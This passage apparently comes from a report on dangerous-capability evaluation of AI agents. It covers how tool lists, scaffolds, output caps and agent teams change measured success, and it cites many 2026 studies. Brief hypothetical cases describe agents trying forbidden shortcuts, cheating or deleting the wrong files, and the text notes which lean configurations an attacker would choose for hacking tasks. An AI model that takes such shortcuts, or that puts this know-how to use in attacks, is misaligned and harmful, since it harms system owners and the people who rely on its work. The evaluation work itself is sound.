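Even a single tool can lower a score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call the loss the "tool-use tax" and split it into parts. Their main test used school maths problems from a benchmark called GSM8K, most of them with distracting sentences added. They changed the set-up one step at a time, from a model that reasons in plain text to an agent with a calculator:

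| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning, no tools | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Same, with the prompt in tool-calling format | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Agent that can call a dummy tool with no useful output | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Agent that can call a working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The format lowers the score from the first row to the second. The tool-calling procedure, in which the model has to stop, write a call, wait and continue, lowers it from the second row to the third. The tool itself raises it from the third row to the fourth. For GPT-4.1-mini, these changes are −4, −38 and +28 points, a net loss of 14.

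The net loss is more reliable than the split. A dummy tool adds procedure, but it also gives the model a useless reply in the middle of its work, which probably accounts for some of the 38 points. The gain attributed to a working calculator would then include undoing damage that only the dummy caused. The distracting sentences explain little of the loss, since all three models lost slightly more on the original problems than on average.

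Zhang and colleagues also replaced the calculator with one that always returned the correct final answer. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 82.2%, still below the 90.7% it scored with no tools.

GPT-4.1-mini rarely needed the calculator. Of the 780 problems it solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy, it also solved 744 (95%) by plain reasoning. On HotPotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several texts, the corresponding overlap was only 56%, and using tools lowered the score by a net 0.6 points. Tools hurt performance most where the model could already solve the problems without them. These are small or old models, though, and a newer one may handle the tool-use procedure far better.

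The pattern is milder in agents that work with images. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents with tools did not consistently outperform the same agents without them. Many of the tool calls only confirmed what the model had already worked out.

Average accuracy can hide the value of a tool. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two scaffolds, each tested with two models and two sets of questions. Average accuracy fell in three of four cases in the scaffold ZeroClaw and rose in three of four in OpenCode. In OpenCode, the model Kimi had four attempts at each of 30 competition maths problems. It got 116 of the 120 attempts right without tools and 104 with them. But without tools it solved 29 problems every time and never solved the last one, while with tools it solved all 30 at least once. Someone who can check answers and retry would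 prefer the tools. A difference of one problem might be luck, but average accuracy could also hide a dangerous task that only the agent with tools can do.

### From 49 tools to 741

Kate and colleagues tested how the number of available tools affects accuracy, using 858 requests that a model could answer by calling the right function. They mixed that function in with randomly chosen others and lengthened the list from about 49 tools to about 741. On the simplest set of requests, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% at best to 76% at worst, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 93% to 22%. The reported losses across models range from 7% to 85%, excluding Mistral Large, whose accuracy fell to zero on all three sets.

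These figures somewhat overstate the effect of tool count because they compare a model's best result with its worst, and the researchers also varied the right function's position in the list, which had a large effect. On the other hand, the extra functions were random and mostly unlike the right one, whereas the 58 tools in Anthropic's example include many similar tools. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

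A longer tool list does not always hurt performance in proportion to its length. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolLoad-Bench, a benchmark that separately adjusts the complexity of the chain of tool calls a task needs and the ambiguity of the task's presentation. As the load increased, performance fell off "cliffs" instead of declining smoothly, at a different point for each model. An evaluator who finds no loss between 10 tools and 40 should therefore not assume that 80 will cause none.

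Some sudden drops in success come from the scaffold. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, gave 20 configurations tasks that needed 2, 6, 14 or 30 tool calls. Success was 91%, 88%, 85% and 0%, respectively. At 30 calls, nearly every run had used up its limit of 128,000 tokens. On other tasks, including some that needed 30 calls, success rose by 97 percentage points when a simple program made the calls instead of the model.

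### Models of late 2026

Xu and colleagues also give the best evidence on whether the problem persists in newer models. Their tasks involve office work with invented records, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. Each task needs six particular tools, which are always among those listed. The other tools are close lookalikes for the wrong workspace, region or collection of records, and the instructions explain how to tell them apart. Two versions of a task differ only in the length of the list, which is 8 or 128 tools.

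With all 128 tools visible throughout, success fell by 17.5 points on average over 21 configurations. In a second version, the list shrank to the six right tools as soon as the agent had used one of them, and the loss was 12.3 points. The averages conceal enormous differences, as these seven configurations show:

| Model | Change with 128 tools visible throughout | Change when the list shrinks | Runs with 128 tools that hit the output cap |
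|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −4.2 | −9.0 | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −16.7 | +2.8 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −41.7 | −24.3 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −50.0 | −52.1 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | −59.7 | −53.5 | 56% |

The last column, from the runs with the shrinking list, explains most of the large losses. The scaffold capped each response at 1,024 tokens, which for many models included their reasoning. With 128 tools, some models used all of these tokens reasoning about the list. Of the 411 runs with 128 tools that hit the cap, 391 ended before the agent had called a tool. The automatic grader labelled such runs as failures to select the right tool, although the agent had selected none.

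Xu and colleagues then raised the cap to 16,384 tokens for the six configurations that hit it most often. The average loss for these configurations shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. In a separate experiment on two heavily affected configurations, a cap of 4,096 tokens reduced the loss only from 23.6 points to 21.3, because many responses still hit the cap. An evaluator who stopped there would have wrongly blamed the tools. The effect of extra tools here depends on the compute budget, so an evaluator who tests the two separately can misjudge both.

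The cap does not explain all of the losses, because GPT-5.6 Luna never hit it in the main runs but still lost 16.7 points when the long list stayed visible. The experiment with the larger cap used only the shrinking list, so it doesn't show how much of the loss would remain if all 128 tools stayed visible to the end.

The effect has shrunk to almost nothing for the strongest models in the test, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose results changed by at most one task in 72. Anthropic's internal tests also found a smaller effect in a newer model. When the company let its models search for tools instead of showing them every tool, Opus 4 improved by 25 points and the later Opus 4.5 by 8.6. But Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 97% and 100% of the tasks with eight tools, and most of these tasks take only a few calls. Such easy tasks leave little room to detect a loss that builds up over a long attack.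 The 21 configurations tested did not include Claude Fable or OpenAI's Astra models.

### Loading tools only when a task needs them

Defenders of the rich configuration can reasonably reply to most of these objections that the harm comes from showing the model every tool at once, and that a scaffold can give an agent access to a thousand tools without doing so. In Anthropic's version, the model is first given only a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens. When the model searches for a tool, the scaffold loads the three to five best matches. This cut the tokens used for tool descriptions by 85%. With a large library of tools, it also raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

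In an earlier experiment, reported in *RAG-MCP*, Gan and Sun (2025) stored descriptions of MCP servers in an index, searched it by meaning for each task and showed the model only the best match. On web search tasks, the model Qwen-max picked the right server 43.1% of the time, compared with 13.6% when it saw every description and 18.2% when a plain keyword filter shortened the list. The average prompt shrank from 2,134 tokens to 1,084.

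This is a large relative gain, but 43% is still poor, and the comparison used only 20 trials per method. A prompt of 2,134 tokens also has no room for a very long list. In a stress test with up to 11,100 servers, success was above 90% when the right server was among the first 30 or so, but most attempts failed when it was beyond about the 100th position. Gan and Sun attribute this to the search itself, which gets less precise as the index grows.

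Filtering thus replaces one risk with another, since the model cannot use a tool that the search misses. The length of the shortlist also matters. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) varied it according to how confident the search was, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time, against 87.1% when it always saw five tools. But on a set of 3,251 tools, the flexible list included only 17% of those that the search had ranked sixth to twentieth, and a fixed list of five included none of them.

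How often a search finds the right tool varies widely with the collection and the method. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search over 121 tools that put the right one in a shortlist of three 97.1% of the time. With 2,048 tools that included many lookalikes, Xu and colleagues found that a plain word search put all the necessary tools in a shortlist of 16 only 19.4% of the time. A search that first looked for the right service and then ranked its tools did so 77.8% of the time.

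Extra tools lowered success on one benchmark, and using search to shorten the list lowered it further. *MCPVerse* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 56.6% of the time with exactly the servers each task needed, 52.1% with the benchmark's large standard set, and 39.8% with five servers picked by a search.

Combining the two methods gets closer to monotone behaviour. Suppose an agent does well with a small set of tools, and an evaluator wants to add a thousand more. If the scaffold keeps the original set loaded and puts the rest behind a search, the agent can still do everything it did before, and the only new burden is the search tool. Anthropic similarly advises keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and deferring the rest. If all the tools are behind the search, the agent can lose access to one it relied on, because a new tool can push an old one out of the search results.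 The combined method requires the evaluator to know which tools to keep loaded.

### One specialist tool among sixty others

This matters for dangerous capability tests because an evaluator who wants the strongest configuration will be inclined to turn on every tool. For example, an agent might have to find a flaw in a device's firmware, the software built into its hardware, while working offline. The task is impossible without a decompiler, which turns machine code into readable code. With one, the model has the skill to succeed 70% of the time if it makes no fatal tool mistake in 20 steps. The threshold for concern is 50%. These numbers are invented.

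| Configuration | No fatal tool mistake in one step | None in 20 steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 99.5% | 90% | 0% |
| Command line and decompiler | 99% | 82% | 57% |
| Command line, decompiler and 60 other tools | 97% | 54% | 38% |

The lean configuration, which an attacker who knows the job would choose, is 7 points above the threshold. The richest configuration succeeds 38% of the time, which is 12 points below it. An evaluator who compares only the first row with the last sees tools raise success from 0% to 38%, and may well conclude, wrongly, that the richest configuration is the strongest.

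Putting all the tools behind a search would help only if the search found the right tool often enough. If it found the decompiler 78% of the time, close to the better rate that Xu and colleagues measured, and the agent then did as well as the lean agent, it would succeed 45% of the time, still below the threshold. The search would have to find the decompiler at least 87% of the time for the test to reveal the danger.

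Repeated attempts close most of the gap between the last two rows. With five independent attempts and a reliable checker, the agent with every tool succeeds 91% of the time and the lean agent 99%. This kind of interference makes an agent less reliable but still able to do the task, so an evaluator who counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds will usually still see the danger. Retrying doesn't help an agent that lacks the decompiler or whose search misses it every time.

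None of the experiments above measured interference on a real attack task, so it is uncertain how much a long tool list would lower performance on one. For the strongest closed models, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the loss may be small as long as responses have room for reasoning. The risk of understating a model's abilities is greater for open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose scores fell by 60 and 42 points with the long list. Attackers can run these models on their own machines with any tools and output cap they like.

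An evaluator who doubts that more tools always help can still avoid testing all 1,024 subsets in the earlier example. They could test 11 sets, made up of the full set and a basic kit with each of the ten tools added in turn. These tests would miss a task that needs two specialist tools together if the agent fails it with the full set. An expert in the attack could name such pairs in advance, and each pair would add one more set.

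## Whether a stronger scaffold helps every model and task

Scaffolds can't be ranked by amount, as tools and tokens can, so an evaluator who calls one the strongest is relying on past scores, usually from other models or tasks. That ranking is useful only if it also holds for the new model and the dangerous task.

### Two models in two scaffolds

A scaffold and a model *interact* when the effect of switching scaffolds depends on the model. The smallest experiment that can detect this has two models, two scaffolds and four scores. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran many such comparisons with current models. Two of their scaffolds were OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, and PI, a minimal agent with four tools. They counted how many of 63 tasks each model solved on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs:

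| Model | OpenHands | PI | Effect of switching to PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 (57%) | 19 (30%) | −17 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (49%) | 38 (60%) | +7 tasks |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, −17 − 7 = −24 tasks, or 38 percentage points. If it were zero, an evaluator could find the better scaffold with one model and use it for the next.

An interaction does not always change which scaffold is better. If PI had added seven tasks for GPT-6 Astra and two for Claude, the interaction would be five tasks, but PI would still be the better scaffold for both. The better scaffold differs between models only when the two effects have opposite signs, which statisticians call a crossover. The table shows a crossover, but each model attempted each task only once. PI is clearly the worse scaffold for Claude, since a loss of 17 tasks out of 63 is too large to attribute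 to chance. It is only probably the better one for GPT-6 Astra, since chance could explain a gain of seven.

With more models and scaffolds, an evaluator can calculate how far each pairing departs from what the averages predict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, use this formula for model m in scaffold h:

Δ(m,h) = v(m,h) − (average of m over scaffolds) − (average of h over models) + (average over everything).

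For Claude in OpenHands, this is 36 − 27.5 − 33.5 + 31 = 6, so the pair solved six more tasks than expected from the averages. Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to a different measure, the share of runs that ended normally with a result the grader could read. Their 52,168 runs mostly crossed four scaffolds with four models on six benchmarks. The pairings that did unusually well differed between benchmarks, but one scaffold, OpenCode, came first on an index that averages over models.

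Li and colleagues also found a clear average leader but no scaffold that was best for every model. They crossed four scaffolds with five models on three benchmarks. The openJiuwen scaffold had the highest average score across the models on all three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it was the best scaffold for only one model, Kimi K3. An evaluator who used it for every model there would have recorded 41% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 57% in OpenHands. openJiuwen's lead may be partly an artefact, because Li and colleagues assembled that agent themselves and, on two of the benchmarks, had it tell the model how much time was left.

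### Hung commands and malformed edits

Li and colleagues read transcripts to find out why the pairings differed. Much depended on whether the scaffold reported failures to the model. PI sets no time limit on commands, and in 34 runs on two benchmarks, the agent issued a command that never returned and waited until the task's time ran out. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI, so it rarely needed the scaffold to set one.

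OpenHands has a different weakness. It ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. In openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing, Kimi K3 avoided the error.

A scaffold feature as small as a command timeout can decide whether a model passes a task. Kimi had to move a text box in an image, and in both the PI and openJiuwen scaffolds it ran a script that left the image editor waiting indefinitely for input. In PI, the run hung until the 40-minute limit. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message, and Kimi then found the mistake, checked the image and passed in 11 minutes. The failure in PI is therefore poor evidence that Kimi could not do the task.

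Some interactions are therefore defects that can be fixed. Giving PI a default time limit would probably help the models that do not set their own and do little harm to GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who reads the failed runs and fixes such defects may produce a scaffold that beats both originals. But this fix does not help on every task. A 300-second limit lets an agent recover when an image editor hangs, but it could also interrupt a password search that needs three hours.

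### A preregistered comparison on GAIA

The most detailed test of whether scaffold rankings carry over from one model to another comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Starace registered the hypotheses and the design before collecting the data. The tasks were 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) questions from GAIA, the set of research questions that also appears on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds:

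- *ReAct* is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- *Planner-actor-rater* gives the same model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- *Planner-then-executor* has the model write one full plan without tools and then follow it in a fresh session.

That makes 139 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished. These are the success rates on the harder questions, leaving out the runs that a software fault destroyed:

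| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. This held within the Claude family on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap in the experiment. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models, but Starace rejected the prediction that they shrink as models become more capable.

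That rejection is weaker than it looks, because the three scaffolds did not all have the same tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor instead. The 28-point gap for Opus between ReAct and planner-actor-rater therefore reflects both the scaffold and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and on the harder questions the gap between them is 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini and less than 5 for each of the other three models. Haiku is the weakest of the five, so this comparison fits the original prediction fairly well.

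The same comparison shows the clearest crossover in the study. Haiku did 26 points better with the rater than with the single plan, while Gemini did 11 points worse. The confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero. Neither planning scaffold is stronger for both models, even with the same tools and questions.

The missing runs also affect the headline gap of 28 points for Opus. All of them were on Claude models, and most failed because Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the testing software could not read. The table leaves out the runs with that error. Counting them all as failures would cut the gap to 14 points, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 31. The 28-point figure is right only if the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others. The error occurred when the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the agent's history, which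 is more likely in long runs on difficult questions, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, to keep costs predictable. Both planning scaffolds make the model think before it acts. A model with reasoning on already does this to some extent, so the planning step might add less. Capability tests normally use high reasoning effort, so these gaps are a better guide to whether scaffold and model interact than to how large the effect would be in such a test.

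Other predictions failed too. Starace expected planner-then-executor to do best on questions that come with a file to read, since planning the steps should help there. This held in only one of ten comparisons, and that result disappeared when the faulty runs were excluded. More tool calls did not mean higher scores either. On the harder questions, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls, compared with 9 and 6 for the planning scaffolds, but had the lowest score for every model except Haiku.

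### Scaffolds built for a benchmark

A scaffold designed for a particular kind of task should be more likely than a general one to be the strongest for that task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tested this in 2026 with data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which often runs the same model in both a general scaffold and one made for the benchmark.

On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialist scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one called Open Deep Research improved some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues do not know why the two cases differ. One plausible reason is that the ScienceAgentBench scaffold is built around debugging, where the model runs its program and gets error messages that any model can use to correct it. A scaffold for open-ended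 research instead prescribes a way of working, which may suit some models but not others.

Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, although some used many more tokens to do so. This does not establish a general rule, because the comparison depends on one general scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code, and a weaker baseline would have made every alternative look better. The specialist scaffolds may also fit the benchmark too closely to do as well on similar tasks elsewhere, though this hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one task done.

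Vats and Golev found much less difference between scaffolds in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the source of the earlier figures on success rates and token use. All the gaps in success rate except the largest were compatible with no difference. The scaffolds were general-purpose tools for the same kind of programming work, so we would expect smaller differences between them than between a research scaffold and a code-writing one. The study's fifty tasks were also too few to detect a modest gap.

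But a 40-fold difference in tokens is more than five doublings of the budget, and success on hacking tasks keeps rising with each doubling. Two scaffolds that look equal under a generous token cap could perform very differently under a tight one, so a scaffold ranking holds only for the budget used to measure it.

A more elaborate scaffold is not necessarily better. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 23.2% in SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, and 38.8% in Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores in three scaffolds ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and a minimal one came within a point of the best.

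The narrower range for the newer models is only weak support for Starace's original prediction, because the scores come from different teams and mix two versions of Claude. The later Claude Opus 5's scores also varied by 27 points between scaffolds on the harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 4. All these results probably mean that scaffolds matter less once a model can do most of the tasks in a set, and matter again when the tasks get harder. If so, the choice of scaffold will remain important in dangerous capability tests, because the tasks of most concern are near the limit of what the model can do.

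### How a scaffold breaks correct answers

A scaffold that helps a weak model can interfere with a strong one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one AI model, the builder, write a scaffold for another, the target. The 3,900 questions came from four benchmarks about what people in a story know, believe or want. The builder could practise on 5% of them, and the researchers then tested the scaffold on the full set.

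The weaker target, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 48.8% without a scaffold and an average of 76.3% with one. All 57 scaffolds in the main experiment improved on the bare model, and the best reached 91.2%. In a direct comparison, five builders wrote scaffolds for this model and for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 20 combinations of builder and benchmark per target. Gemini fell below its unaided score in 9 of its 20 combinations, even though its overall average rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, while GPT-5.4-mini never did.

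A little algebra explains the difference. Let p be the share of questions the model answers correctly on its own. Suppose the scaffold fixes a share f of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones. The change in the score is

(1 − p) × f − p × b,

which is positive only if p is below f / (f + b). The eight strongest scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini fixed an average of 83% of its errors and broke 7% of its correct answers. A scaffold with those rates helps any model that starts below 0.83 / 0.90, or about 92%. A cruder one that fixes 40% and breaks 10% stops helping at 80%.

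Gemini scored 98% on one of the four benchmarks without a scaffold, which left few errors to fix. A scaffold that corrected 83% of its wrong answers and made 7% of its right ones wrong would have lowered that score by about five points. The actual average drop was two points, perhaps because builders adapted and more often let the model answer alone on that benchmark. On another benchmark, which asks what one person thinks another believes, Gemini fell from 82% to 77%.

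Qian and colleagues call this over-scaffolding. Extra instructions, rules and routing can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and a model closer to a perfect score has more correct answers to lose. They also found a strong correlation between a model's room for improvement and its gain from a scaffold. The correlation is partly arithmetic, since a model that scores 98% cannot gain more than two percentage points.

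Even a scaffold that is far better on average may not dominate the bare model. The best scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini corrected 1,717 wrong answers but turned 105 of the bare model's right answers wrong, about one in twenty. Some of those 105 losses are probably due to chance, but an evaluator who wants the best score on each task should also count the bare model's successes.

These were short questions, not long jobs with tools. On one benchmark, the scaffolds answered most of the questions with ordinary code, without using the target model, so the gain on that benchmark measures the builder's skill more than any hidden ability in the target. An evaluator concerned about attackers should still count that gain. Someone could have a strong model write a scaffold for a weaker one with public weights, and the pair might then do what the weaker model cannot do alone.

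A well-designed scaffold can help both models on average. Qian and colleagues also tested a scaffold that human researchers had designed for this kind of question, and it raised GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to about 94% each. The gain was 45 points for one and 18 for the other, so the interaction between scaffold and model is large.

### Teams of agents

Adding agents is a scaffold choice, though it resembles adding a resource. Whether a larger team can always do what a smaller one did depends on how the agents share work and combine their results.

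Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 configurations with models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their outputs. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In a third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. Each team shared roughly the same total budget as the single agent. These are the average success rates:

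| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Coordinator |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Debate |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Debate |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 51.1% | Coordinator and discussion |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Coordinator and discussion |

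The best kind of team changes with the task, and on the last two benchmarks every kind did worse than a single agent. In Minecraft, independent agents did worst, scoring 17.0%. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from an 80.8% gain to a 70.0% loss, with an average loss of 0.3%. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences in them are weak evidence.

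The transcripts make the two extremes easy to understand. An analyst's question about a merger divides into regulatory news, company filings and effects on the business, and separate agents can look into each at the same time. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. With several agents, the coordinator assigned the recipe to one, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third was necessary. The messages among them used up tokens that they needed for the work.

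Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the software and Minecraft results, but not all of their data. A team of debating agents improved on a single agent that solved 62.9% of the office tasks, while a coordinator lowered the score on the command-line tasks, where a single agent solved 34.4%. Whether a task divides into parts seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help than how hard the task is.

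The experiment also differs from a real attack. It rightly fixed the total budget to isolate the effect of organisation, but an attacker can pay for more agents without giving each one less. And it joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing or testing them. If an attacker can check each result, independent agents are repeated attempts, and adding more never lowers the chance of success. The losses come from splitting a budget, from communication between agents, and from combining answers without a way to tell which is right.

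Communication between agents can lower accuracy even when more agents bring more information. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, showed each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and had agents exchange guesses in pairs until the group settled. The groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents, according to Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a summary from NTT Research. With GPT-4o agents, accuracy rose up to 16 agents, levelled off at 32 and fell beyond that.

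In one game, agents had to identify the flag of France. A group of four had too little evidence between them, and a group of 16 agreed on the right answer. A group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag is also red and white. Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a model in which some pieces of evidence identify the right country, some point to a wrong one, and others are ambiguous. Agents with ambiguous evidence copy others, while the rest mostly keep their view.

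Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of pieces identify the true flag and 2% point to the rival. The chance that a group of N agents includes someone who knows the truth and nobody convinced of the rival is 0.98^N − 0.83^N, which is 45% for 4 agents, 67% for 16 and 27% for 64. A small group may lack the decisive evidence, and a large one almost always includes a few agents who keep arguing for the wrong country. In the full model, average accuracy falls only if the undecided agents also tend to side with the rival in evenly divided groups.

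The peak of 16 is specific to this game, this model and this way of communicating. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying the results directly to working systems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web applications, found that about eight agents was best, but it judged this by the fewest tokens per agent, not by the most successful result. An evaluator could not assume that either number is the strongest team size for an attack.

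The split in the flag game also matters less if someone can check the answers. The divided group of 64 still contained many agents with the right answer, so a user who could try both countries would find it. A user who can't check the answers has to act on what the group reports, so a smaller team may be the stronger configuration.

### Which scaffolds an evaluator can rank

The best-supported claim is that a scaffold fitted to the task usually beats both a bare model and a general-purpose scaffold. With GPT-5.4-mini, every builder's scaffold beat the bare model. The jump on CORE-Bench between two scaffolds is another reason for an evaluator to look for a good fit. A fitted scaffold's advantage is least reliable when the model already solves most of the tasks unaided, which is also when the choice of scaffold matters least for finding a danger.

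There is no comparable ordering among good general-purpose scaffolds, between simple and complex ones, or between small and large teams. The scaffold from the model's own developer is a sensible default, but not always the best choice. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks and trailed OpenHands by 8 points on the third. OpenAI's Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

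Testing one more scaffold can recover much of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4, using only openJiuwen would have understated at least one model's score by 16 points, compared with its best score across the four scaffolds that all five models used. Taking each model's better score from openJiuwen and OpenHands cuts the largest shortfall to 6 points. That pair looks good partly because it was chosen after the results were known, and a different pair might have been better for an attack task, which none of these studies included.

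## Whether the most capable configuration also behaves worst

So far, the strongest configuration has meant the one that solves the most tasks. The argument for testing only that configuration also needs its fourth premise, that the threshold concerns capability and not propensity. Many harms don't fit that premise. An agent can damage a system because it misread an instruction, cheat because it saw other agents cheat, or help an attacker because its filters are weak. The configuration that solves the most tasks may be the least or the most likely to fail in these ways.

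### How far a capability score limits harm

Let a(c) be the chance that the model in configuration c attempts a harmful act, g(c) the chance that nothing blocks the attempt, and s(c) the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds. The probability of harm per use, which the section on expected use called h(c), is then

h(c) = a(c) × g(c) × s(c).

A dangerous capability test measures only s. The evaluators switch off the filters and use a helpful-only model, which brings a and g close to 1. If the strongest configuration c\* dominates, then s(c) ≤ s(c\*), and because a and g cannot exceed 1, h(c) ≤ s(c\*) for every configuration. A very low score therefore rules out frequent harm from any configuration, whatever the model's tendencies. If c\* succeeds in 2% of its attempts at an attack, no other configuration can cause that harm in more than 2% of uses, even if it tries every time.

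We can conclude much less from a high score. If c\* succeeds 60% of the time, h(c) can lie anywhere between 0 and 60%, and the configurations' ranking by harm depends on a and g. In a made-up example, a strong model tries a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its tasks and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, while a weaker model tries it in 10% and succeeds in 30%. The strong model then does harm in 0.6% of tasks and the weaker one in 3%.

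The limit is also useless for harms that take no skill. Any agent with a web browser can send a false report, and any agent with a command line can delete a folder, so s is close to 1 for both strong and weak models.

Accidents don't fit the formula because the agent never attempts harm. Suppose a strong agent deletes the wrong files in one clean-up job in 1,000, and a weaker agent does so in one in 100. The weaker agent makes this mistake ten times as often, though both would get full marks on a test of whether they can delete files. However, people tend to give stronger agents bigger jobs and wider access. If each mistake by the strong agent does more than ten times as much damage, the strong agent is still the greater risk.

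### The same questions in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much scaffolds change behaviour. The study used six models available in February 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks. These cover social bias, truthfulness, the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each model answered in four conditions:

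- directly, with no scaffold;
- in a ReAct loop with a few simple tools;
- with a critic, a second call to the same model that reviews the first answer;
- in a *map-reduce* scaffold, where the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

That makes 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data.

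The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, and the benchmark explained 15.1%. ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

A scaffold can make one answer in 14 unsafe even though scaffolds explain only 0.5% of the variation, because most of the variation comes from differences between individual questions. If three quarters of all answers are safe (an assumed figure), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The average safety rates of the four conditions are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 7.3 percentage points below that of the direct condition. The variance among those four numbers is about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.5% of 0.1875.

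The share also hides changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. With 500 questions, chance alone would rarely move a score by more than about 6 points. Yet the average over all six models barely changed, from 33.8% in the direct condition to 34.5% over the four conditions together.

Part of the reason is that three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce step that splits a question usually dropped the answer options. Each part of the scaffold therefore answered an open question, and only the last step saw the original. When Gringras gave three workers the whole question and combined their answers, pooled results hardly changed. In multiple-choice form, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe with the scaffold, the same number as without it.

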